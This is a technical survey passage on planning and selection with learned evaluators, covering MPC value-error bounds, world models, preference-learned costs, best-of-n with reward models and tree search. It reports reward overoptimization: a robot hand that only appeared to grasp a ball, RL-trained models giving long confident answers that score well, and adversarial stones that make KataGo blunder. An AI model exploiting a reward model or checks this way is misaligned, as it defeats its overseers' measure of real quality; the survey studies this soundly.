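Lowrey and colleagues give a much smaller limit for longer horizons, with 1 − γ^H in the denominator. That limit is right for a robot that executes all H actions before planning again, but it can fail for one that replans after every action. For example, suppose a robot on a ring road can, at any step, turn off into a depot for free or pay a toll to drive on. It should turn off at once. Suppose also that H is 2, and that the evaluator overrates by e a robot that has just turned off and underrates by e one that turned off a step earlier. A plan to turn off now then ends in a state rated too low, while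 a plan to drive on and turn off at the next step ends in one rated too high. The robot therefore drives on whenever the toll is below 2γ²e. The planner makes the same comparison at every step, so the robot never turns off, although each plan has it turning off one step later. With γ = 0.99, the discounted tolls can approach a total of 196e, while the smaller limit would allow only 98.5e.

Errors in the world model increase the possible loss in performance. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) bounds this loss with added terms for model error and for a planner that fails to find the best plan. With the usual cap on values, each extra step of horizon increases the model-error term and reduces the effect of the terminal value, so the longest horizon isn't always the best. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a one-step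 bound in which the model's error is multiplied by half the range of possible values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100. A model error of 0.01 then gives a bound of 101, even with a perfect value function. This bound is uninformative because no policy could lose more than 100.

The assumption about e is also very strong, because it has to hold for every situation that a plan might end in, and tests on held-out data can't establish that. Suppose a value function is off by at most 0.1 in 9,999 situations out of 10,000 and is 50 too high in the other one. Its average error is at most about 0.1, but e is 50. If a planner scored 500 plans per step and their endpoints were a random sample of situations, it would score a plan ending in the bad one about once every 20 steps. It would then choose that plan unless another scored at least as well. The samples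 also don't stay random, because each round of CEM moves them towards whatever scored well.

In other cases the limit is far too pessimistic. Adding the same amount to every value makes e larger without changing any decision. Smooth errors can also be nearly harmless. Suppose a cart's position x changes by u at each step, at a cost of x² + u² per step. The lowest possible total cost is 1.618x². If the evaluator doubles that figure, the total cost is 3.6% above the optimum for a planner that looks one step ahead, and 0.08% above it for one that looks two steps ahead.

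Bertsekas (2024) explains in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that planning ahead from an approximate value amounts to a step of Newton's method, a way of solving equations in which each step roughly squares the error once it is small. For problems like the cart, Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* that the loss is at most proportional to the square of the terminal cost's error, under a condition that rules out terminal costs below the true one. This guarantee does not cover a neural network that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few places.

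### Planning with learned features

Many recent planners use a *latent* world model, which predicts the features of the next image instead of the image itself. In *TD-MPC2* (2023), Hansen, Su and Wang train the world model, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy together by trial and error. The planner is a version of MPPI, and the policy supplies a few of its candidate plans. It looks only three steps ahead, so most of a plan's score usually comes from the terminal value. TD-MPC2 did well on 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings for all of them, and a single network with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks.

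In that design, the planner collects the training data, but the value function learns to score the policy's actions, which may rarely appear in that data. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) attributes the value function's persistent overestimates to this mismatch and trains the policy to stay closer to the planner's actions.

Other systems learn from recorded data and need no reward. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes its features from DINOv2, Meta's pretrained image network, and learns only how actions change them. It uses the cross-entropy method to plan actions towards a goal image. In simulation, it succeeded in 98% of trials in a maze, 96% in a two-room task and 90% in a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. One round of planning took most of a minute.

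Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC uses the same idea on real robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the action-dependent part on less than 62 hours of robot video, then tested it in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. The arm reached its target position every time. It picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, with people supplying images of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a world model that generates video.

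Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared design choices for such systems, which they call JEPA-WMs, in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* Their best design outperformed DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC. CEM was the most reliable planner overall. Gradient descent worked well when the score changed smoothly, but it got stuck in navigation tasks where the robot had to move away from the goal first to get around a wall.

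*LeWorldModel*, or LeWM (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), mainly improves speed. It has about 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pre-trained image networks, with competitive results. Planning still takes about a second, which is slow for a moving vehicle. A faster planner can also search longer, which makes it more likely to exploit the world model's errors. Some planners therefore penalize plans that differ too much from the training data.

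### Learning the objective from preferences

An engineer can often tell which of two test runs looks better without being able to write down why. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, turn such judgements into a cost for the planner. Let σ(A) be the cost of run A. The model's probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(σ(A) − σ(B)))

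Training adjusts σ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, much as a reward model learns from comparisons of answers. The planner then minimizes σ directly. The world model and the limits on the controller's actions stay as the engineers wrote them.

Krupa and colleagues tested this in simulation on three masses connected by springs, which the controller had to bring to rest. They replaced the person with a programmed rule that selected the run that settled sooner or, in a tie, the run with the smaller peak force.

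| Source of the weights in σ | Correct choices on test pairs | Median settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| 20 comparisons | 90.6% | 16 | over 30 | 0.51 |
| 100 comparisons | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| 400 comparisons | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 comparisons | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

With 20 comparisons, the learned cost function predicted preferences better than random weights did, but the controller that used it took longer to settle. The cost function with the highest test accuracy didn't produce the best controller either. This is probably because the test pairs came from other controllers, while MPC searches for new runs that minimize the learned cost.

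The comparisons also have to cover everything that matters. Without the tie-break on force, they were judged only on speed. The controller trained on 1,000 of these comparisons had a median settling time of 5 steps, but it pushed much harder, and its average peak force rose to 6.38.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods for choosing the most informative pairs of runs, since people won't compare hundreds of runs for every machine. The first picks pairs from a fixed pool, favouring those whose outcome the current model can't predict. Nearly identical runs always meet that criterion but provide little information, so the method also favours pairs that differ from those already labelled and whose two runs differ from each other. The second method runs the newest controller and a randomly chosen earlier one from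 the same starting position, and a person judges which run is better. This gives the evaluator training data on the kinds of runs that its own planner produces.

Both methods began with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more. In simulated runs from 200 starting positions, the first method's controller did better than one trained on 300 pairs in 101 cases, and the second method's did better in 98, as judged by the programmed rule. So 40 comparisons did about as well as 300. The count of 40 slightly understates the human input needed, because after each new comparison the team trained two versions of the cost and kept the one whose controller had the shorter worst-case settling time. They point out that in practice a person would have to make that choice too.

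### A value function in place of a cost map

How hard a slope is to cross depends on how the vehicle drives it. A car might roll over at high speed but get down safely at low speed, and an ordinary cost map gives the slope the same score in both cases. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* takes the score from the vehicle's own controller.

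The team first trained a network to drive between waypoints in a simulator, with rewards for progress and penalties for damage and jolts. At the same time, they trained a value function to estimate how well the network would do from a given position, based on a small elevation map of the ground ahead. The planner samples 100 paths of up to 40 metres, with a waypoint every 4 metres. At each waypoint, it adds a small penalty for distance from the goal and subtracts the learned value. The driving network then follows the path with the lowest total.

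On 64 new pairs of start and goal points in the simulator, the system completed 55 routes, compared with 35 for an MPPI planner that scored distance and pitch. The system got stuck 7 times, compared with 28 for the MPPI planner. It also had 23 severe vertical jolts, compared with 387, even though it drove much farther in total. It often took a longer route and followed existing trails, although nobody had labelled them.

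The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the value function, because the new system also had the trained driving network. The team also left some terms, such as rollover risk, out of the baseline's cost function. The tests took place in the same simulated lakebed as the training, and plants there had no effect on how the vehicle moved. Within 40 metres of the goal, the planner doesn't use the value function and scores only distance, so it could still choose a bad path at the end.

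The initial value estimates correctly ranked smooth ground above rough ground but were far too low. The team used recorded drives to correct their scale, which matters because the planner adds the value to a distance cost. They also tried updating the value function every two seconds while driving. This gave a slightly smoother ride but completed no more routes, and it ran out of time on six routes, compared with two without the updates.

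## Choosing the best of many sampled answers with a reward model

Krupa and colleagues' controller learned its cost function from comparisons between test runs, and a reward model learns to score a language model's answers in much the same way. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It has one main setting, n, which makes it convenient for measuring how true quality changes as search gets stronger.

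### Training a reward model

Engineers usually start from a pretrained language model. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, they replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. That number, r(x, A), is the score of answer A to question x. The formula that Krupa and colleagues used to turn costs into preferences, known as the Bradley-Terry model, also works for these scores once the sign is reversed. For each pair, training tries to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice:

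loss = ln(1 + e^(r(x, rejected answer) − r(x, chosen answer)))

If both answers have the same score, the probability is one half and the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down with a strength equal to 1 minus the probability, which is 0.88 for the pair in the wrong order and 0.12 for the pair already ranked correctly.

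The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers to the same question, so the data can't determine how scores for different questions relate. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about South African politics, but not to those about arithmetic, would leave the loss unchanged. Best-of-n isn't affected, because it also compares answers to one question at a time. But a rule such as "pass the question to a person if the best score is below 2" would need separate calibration.

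### How far best-of-n moves the answers

Imagine ranking every answer the language model could give by its score, and let u be the share of draws that score no higher than a given answer. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws tends to land near the top, with density nu^(n−1), because all the other draws have to fall below it. The KL divergence from the language model's ordinary output is the average logarithm of that density. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so

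KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate against a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

The figure for n = 256 is almost one nat below the 5.5 nats for choosing from a fixed list of 256 answers, because the comparison is with the language model, which would produce a different list next time.

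The formula is exact only if the scores vary continuously, so that answers never repeat or tie. Researchers used it for years as though it always held, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general an upper bound. Suppose a model answers only yes or no, with equal probability, and the reward model scores yes higher. However many samples the system draws, it can at most always answer yes, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

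The formula is usually close for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that it is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no single answer has a probability above δ. With n = 16 and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.

They also prove the limit on the win rate in the table's last column. If a system draws one more answer after the first n, the new one is as likely as any of the others to be the best, so it beats the selected answer with probability 1/(n + 1). The selected answer therefore wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time. These wins are based on the reward model's scores, and people may disagree with them.

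### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

To find out whether better scores mean better answers, someone has to judge the selected answers independently. Human judgement is too expensive for the number of answers involved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large reward model stand in for people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score as the truth. They called this the *gold* model.
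2. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a language model and always preferred the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team held back a tenth for testing.
3. The team trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. For each question, they drew many answers from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, selected the best one by proxy score, and looked up its gold score.

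They could use one large pool of answers for every value of n by averaging the result over all possible subsets of size n.

As n grew, the proxy score of the selected answers kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how fast that improvement wears off. The slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is zero, and the system would do as well by returning a random sample.

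With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain is still 1.16 at 60,000 samples and doesn't fall to zero until 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples. The decline is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence for the curve than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

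Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One trained on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 expected from chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy.

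Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't make it exploit the proxy more. The larger model started from better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

### What the gold model can and can't show

One of the questions in the experiment was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? A proxy with 12 million parameters selected these answers:

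| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

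The system chose the right answer, a sponge, with ten samples but a wrong one with thirty. Results for single questions fluctuate like this, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

The last row shows a weakness of the method. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so by its scores the search ended on its best answer yet, but a person who knows the riddle would disagree. The gold model was itself trained on human comparisons, and it too can be wrong about unusual answers.

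A synthetic gold standard is therefore good for measuring how well a reward model holds up against the source of its own labels. It is cheap and can score any number of answers, and researchers can change one factor at a time. But it doesn't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too much for the results to transfer to people. Their gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, and when both overrate the same bad answer, it counts as a success, so the real decline could well begin earlier than the measured one.

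### How many comparisons a search needs

A 2026 experiment repeated this design with newer models and described the effect of data more precisely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, began with a simplified theory in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns from M comparisons, and any given answer has a probability p of being a candidate for the question at hand. Whatever the method of selection, the average gain then satisfies

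gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so roughly 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the question. If that number is 20, the second term is ln 21, or 3.04. Best-of-n reaches a KL of 3.04 with about 56 samples, and drawing more can't raise the limit above 2.47σ. To raise it further, a team needs more comparisons as well as more samples.

The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The team trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n, the number of answers it chose from. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which explained between 97% and 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Each tenfold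 increase in data therefore adds a little less than the one before.

The plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when the team added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold scores, which aren't available in normal use. A developer who can't measure true quality may choose an n well past the peak or stop too early.

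### Rare wrong answers

Researchers can check answers to mathematics problems without a gold model, so they can also measure how much a perfect evaluator could improve results. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, and found that it kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. A system can benefit from higher coverage only if it can pick out the correct sample.

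In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models choose among sampled answers. Using four open language models and four reward models, they drew ten answers to each of 500 competition problems. For most of the language models, best-of-n was less than 5% better than a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs no evaluator. For the smallest language model, best-of-n was worse than the vote with every reward model. In both cases, an oracle that always recognized a correct answer did far better, so the reward models' judgement was the main limit on performance.

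With 32 samples per problem, majority voting did better on easy problems and best-of-n did better on hard ones. This makes sense because a model that usually gets a problem right produces a correct majority, which the reward model can't improve on but may override with a wrong answer. On a hard problem, the majority is often wrong, and even an unreliable reward model may pick a correct answer from the minority.

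Li and colleagues also found that the reward models made more mistakes as n grew, with additional samples more often replacing a correct choice with a wrong one. The highest-scoring wrong answer to a problem was usually rare, appearing fewer than five times among the samples. Their explanation is that the training pairs cover only a small part of what a language model can produce, so more samples bring in more answers of kinds that the reward model never saw in training, and it gives some of them very high scores.

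Best-of-n can fail even when the reward model misjudges only a rare answer. In an invented example, a language model gives the right answer 70% of the time, a common wrong answer 29% of the time and a rare wrong answer 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, so best-of-n succeeds only when the samples include the right answer and not the rare wrong one.

| n | Chance of returning the right answer |
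|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

This reward model would rarely misrank a random pair of different answers, because the pair would rarely include the rare answer. The accuracy of a majority vote would approach 100% as n grew. The fall is much steeper than in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, whose curve averages over many questions with different errors.

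Making the samples more varied had a similar effect to drawing more of them. When Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, best-of-n became steadily less accurate. Coverage and the majority vote stayed about the same until the temperature went above 0.9.

Their remedy, called CRISP, groups the samples by final answer and adds up the normalized scores in each group, so a common answer's combined score can exceed a rare answer's single high score. It also stops early when the samples mostly agree, and starts new samples from the opening steps of good earlier ones. With a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, the smallest language model's accuracy on the same competition problems rose from 61% with plain best-of-n to 76% with CRISP. The accuracy of the larger of the two language models in this test rose from 62% to 67%.

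Grouping alone probably doesn't explain those gains, because the comparison included a weighted form of best-of-n that also groups matching answers and adds up their scores. It scored 60% and 62%. CRISP's results also depend on the reward model. With a reward model that scored only finished answers, CRISP reached 49% on the larger language model, while a simple majority vote reached 57%.

### Selection in current systems

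Commercial systems now use parallel samples routinely. According to tianpan.co's *Best-of-N Is an Architecture, Not a Benchmark Trick* (2026), AI labs commonly report benchmark scores with "parallel test-time compute" in their launch posts. A score with that label could come from selection by a reward model, a vote or some other method. The software company Red Hat offers its customers both best-of-n and majority voting. Its *Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling* presents them as ways to get better answers from a model by using more computing per question, without changing the model's weights.

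In programming, a system can run each candidate instead of relying only on a learned score. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a system in which a model writes ten candidate edits for each software problem, along with a test for each edit. The system runs the tests, keeps the three edits that pass the most, and starts a separate process to choose among them. The model's tests can check for the wrong behavior, so an edit can pass them all and still be wrong.

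### Choosing among robot actions

Best-of-n also works for robots that have a learned policy and no planner. A *vision-language-action model* takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the basket", and outputs a small movement of the arm. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, added a selection step to OpenVLA, an open model of this kind:

1. OpenVLA proposes a few movements.
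2. A majority vote decides whether the gripper should be open or closed.
3. The system fits a bell curve to the proposed movements and draws 16 new candidates from it, which is much faster than running OpenVLA 16 times.
4. A verifier with 7 billion parameters scores the candidates, and the arm executes the best one.

The team trained the verifier on recorded demonstrations, without new human labels. For each moment in a demonstration, they had a policy propose several movements, then compared these in pairs and marked the one closer to the demonstrator's movement as the winner, which gave 20 million comparisons. They used the Bradley-Terry loss with an added term that pushes the gap between two scores to match the difference between the movements' errors, so that a bad mistake is penalized more than a slight one.

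On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the robot succeeded in 60% of trials (24), compared with 35% (14) for OpenVLA alone, though each system had only 40 trials. Simulations also showed gains of 9 points on familiar tasks and 6.7 points on a set of longer ones.

Selection with V-GPS, an older verifier, did worse than no selection, both in simulation and on the real robot, where it succeeded in 30% of trials. The amount of training data also made a large difference. In simulation, Kwok and colleagues' verifier improved on OpenVLA alone only after training on more than a million comparisons.

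With an oracle that knew the demonstrator's movement, choosing from 10,000 candidates reduced OpenVLA's error by 59%. Like coverage in mathematics, this measures only how good the best candidate is. The real system used only 16 candidates, all close to what OpenVLA had suggested, so the verifier had few strange movements to overrate. Selection took about 650 milliseconds, so the system could choose only about 1.5 movements per second. The comparisons also treat the demonstrator's movement as the only right one, although other movements may also be good.

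### Best-of-n or reinforcement learning

When developers use the reward model for training instead, as Liu and colleagues explain, they usually adjust the language model to maximize

average score − τ × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

where τ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/τ), the same kind of weighting that MPPI applies to plans. In practice, developers approximate it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the model in many small updates.

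Training the language model further takes a lot of computing once, but afterwards the model writes only one answer per question. Best-of-n skips this training but multiplies the computing needed for every question. Suppose training takes as much computing as writing ten million answers. Best-of-16 writes 15 extra answers per question, so it uses more computing in total after about 670,000 questions, even without counting the scoring. The system can generate the samples in parallel, so the user may not have to wait much longer.

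Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same proxies. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, in KL, for the same improvement, and its gold score followed a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

With reinforcement learning, the gold score began to decline at a higher KL than with best-of-n, but this doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because some of the changes that training makes add to the KL without affecting either score. For a given proxy score, the two methods had similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning did somewhat worse at first and then reached a higher peak. A KL limit that suits best-of-n therefore can't simply be reused for reinforcement learning.

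The KL penalty didn't help much in that experiment either. It raised the model's proxy score at a given KL but not its gold score, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues found the same dependence on data for best-of-n and for the ideal solution, which they approximated by reweighting sampled answers. They did not train a language model, so their finding doesn't cover any further effects of PPO training.

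Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning also differ in how often they can produce rare answers. If a language model gives a certain answer once in a million draws, a best-of-16 sample will include it about once in 62,500 attempts. Reinforcement learning can make such an answer common, because each update starts from the model that the previous one produced. This helps when the answer is very good, but it can also make an answer common because the reward model overrates it. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, when a run goes too far, the training reward usually keeps rising while results on other tests peak and then decline, and the model may turn to long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

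If developers discover such a flaw in a best-of-n system, they can lower n, install a corrected reward model or switch to a majority vote without changing the language model. They can also use different reward models for different customers. After reinforcement learning, the flaw is in the language model's weights, and removing it usually requires training the model further or going back to an earlier version.

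If developers replace the language model in a best-of-n system, the reward model may misjudge the new model's answers because it was trained on the old model's. Reinforcement learning has this problem within a single run, since the answers change as training proceeds. Developers can pause the run to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run into k such rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score, assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up. They did not test those assumptions.

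Some developers combine best-of-n sampling with training. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta did this for Llama 2, using best-of-n to produce good answers and then training the language model to imitate them. The trained model gives much of the benefit of best-of-n while generating only one answer, but it has to be trained again if the reward model changes.

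## Searching a tree of moves or reasoning steps with a learned evaluator

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, while a tree search also scores unfinished ones, such as a mid-game position or the first few steps of a proof, and uses those scores to decide which to continue. A wrong score can therefore make the search drop a good option before following it to the end.

### Alpha-beta search

Minimax search, which Shannon proposed for chess, treats a game as a tree with a position at each fork and a branch for each legal move. The program follows the branches to some depth, evaluates the positions there and works back to the current position. It takes the highest value among the available moves on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

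Alpha-beta search gets the same result as minimax but skips moves that can't affect it. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White half a pawn ahead. After the second, the program finds a reply that leaves White a pawn behind. It can then stop examining the second move, because Black's other replies could only make that move look worse. With 30 legal moves in every position, a minimax search six moves deep (three by each side) evaluates 729 million final positions. Alpha-beta evaluates only about 54,000 if it tries the best moves first.

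Stockfish's learned evaluator is called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". The search evaluates millions of positions per second, so the network has to be fast. The network's large first layer adds up a contribution from each piece on its square. Most moves change only one or two of these contributions, so the program adjusts the old total instead of calculating a new one.

In a two-player game, the opponent's choices limit the harm from an isolated overestimate. Suppose Black has three replies to a move, and their true values for White are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The move is worth 0.2 because Black's best reply is the one with the lowest value for White. If the evaluator overrates the third position by 5, the move's value doesn't change. If it overrates the first by 5, the move's value rises only to 0.4. A robot planning a route lacks this protection because it has no opponent.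 The protection also fails in games when a shared error makes the evaluator overrate all the replies.

### Monte-Carlo tree search and the PUCT rule

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, uses *Monte-Carlo tree search* instead. Its network has two outputs. The *value* estimates who will win from a position, and the *policy* gives each legal move a probability of being the best one. In this report's terms, the value is the evaluator and the policy supplies the proposals. The search builds its tree one position at a time:

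1. Start from the current position and follow the most promising moves until they lead to a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Run the network on that position and add it to the tree.
3. Pass the value back along the path, updating the average value of each move on it.

Each pass through the tree counts as a *visit* to the moves along its path. When the program has used its allotted visits, it usually plays the most visited move. Older versions of Monte Carlo tree search had no value network, so they finished the game with random moves to see who won. The "Monte Carlo" in the name refers to this randomness.

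In step 1, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

This is the PUCT rule. Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability the policy gives that move. N is the total number of visits to moves from this position, n(a) is the number of visits to a, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few visits. A move's bonus shrinks when the search visits that move and grows slowly when it visits others.

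Suppose values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, c is 1, and an untried move has a Q of 0. Move A always returns a value of 0.2 and move B always returns 0.6, but the policy gives A a probability of 0.95 and B only 0.05.

| Visits so far | A's total | B's total | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.050 | A |
| 10 | 0.473 | 0.158 | A |
| 46 | 0.337 | 0.339 | B |
| 47 | 0.339 | 0.771 | B |

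The search doesn't try B until visit 47. If it stops at 50 visits, A has 46 and B has 4, so the program plays A, the worse move. At 100 visits, B leads 54 to 46, so the program plays B. If the policy had given B a probability of 0.01, the search would have first tried B after 581 visits. The value network's estimates for both moves were correct throughout, so the policy alone caused the mistake.

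Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, found the same failure in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that didn't change who was winning. In one position, Black could capture a group of white stones, but with the added stones KataGo saved four black stones instead. It hadn't found the capture after 50 visits because the policy gave that move too low a probability.

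Researchers searched 19 games for positions where adding a single stone would make the Go program KataGo choose a losing move. They found one in 84% of the games when KataGo played from its policy alone, and in 100% when it used five visits. The success rate fell to 79% at 25 visits and 21% at 50. The rise at five visits is only three games, but it suggests that a very short search can't correct the network's mistakes. With two added stones, the attack still worked in 68% of the games at 50 visits.

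KataGo trains its policy and value outputs together on games it plays against itself. The policy learns to predict which moves the search will favour, and the value learns to predict who wins. Each round of training therefore gives the next search better guidance, but only for the kinds of positions that come up in self-play.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Deeper search can correct an evaluator's mistakes, as in Shannon's example of the queen exchange. But in the early 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse moves, an effect called *lookahead pathology*.

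Looking further ahead can make a program's judgment of a position less accurate. Suppose an evaluator can answer only "won" or "lost" and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. The player to move has ten legal moves, all of which lose. If the program evaluates the position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. If it looks one move ahead, it wrongly rates the position as won whenever the evaluator misjudges any of the ten resulting positions, which happens 65% of the time. With two legal moves, the figure would be 19%.

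Looking ahead helps in winning positions. If exactly one of the ten moves wins, the search wrongly reports a loss 3.9% of the time. If five of them win, it makes this mistake about six times in a million, because the evaluator would have to misjudge all five.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarizes a 2010 study by Nau and colleagues, which found that pathology in minimax is worst when each position has many moves, nearby positions have little in common, and the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. In most real games, nearby positions have more in common. A chess player who is a rook ahead, for example, usually has many winning moves, so a few misjudged positions don't matter. An evaluator with more distinct scores also helps, because the search can prefer a clearly won position to a doubtful one. Nau and colleagues still found pathology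 in certain chess subgames and in variants of the board game kalah.

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether Monte-Carlo search can have the same problem. They generated games in which every position is either won or lost. A player in a won position has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with a probability called the *critical rate*. At a rate of 1, only one move wins. For each combination of settings, they ran searches of 10 to 100,000 visits on 500 games, with evaluations that imitated the spread of Stockfish's scores.

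At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and when the search explored widely. At 0.5, it almost never happened. Minimax with alpha-beta also made worse decisions as it searched deeper, particularly at rates of 0.7 and above. These evaluations were finely graded, so the pathology can occur without a coarse scale.

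They also proved that a Monte-Carlo search can get worse even with a perfect evaluator, because it averages the values below each move. Suppose each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. One move after the right choice, 100% of positions are won for the player, and after the wrong choice, 0% are. A level deeper, the figures are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves at each level. A search that spreads its visits evenly therefore averages in many deep positions, where the percentages for the two moves are nearly equal.

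For a search of just 100 visits, the proof requires an exploration constant of about 330, while programs typically use values near 1. The effect appeared in experiments at much lower settings, but those experiments used a version of the search that has no learned policy. A good policy would concentrate the visits on a few moves and probably reduce the problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan also measured critical rates in chess and found that 40–50% of the sampled positions had a rate above 0.9. They didn't show that Monte-Carlo search gets worse with more visits in chess itself, where the rate varies from one position to the next.

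### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

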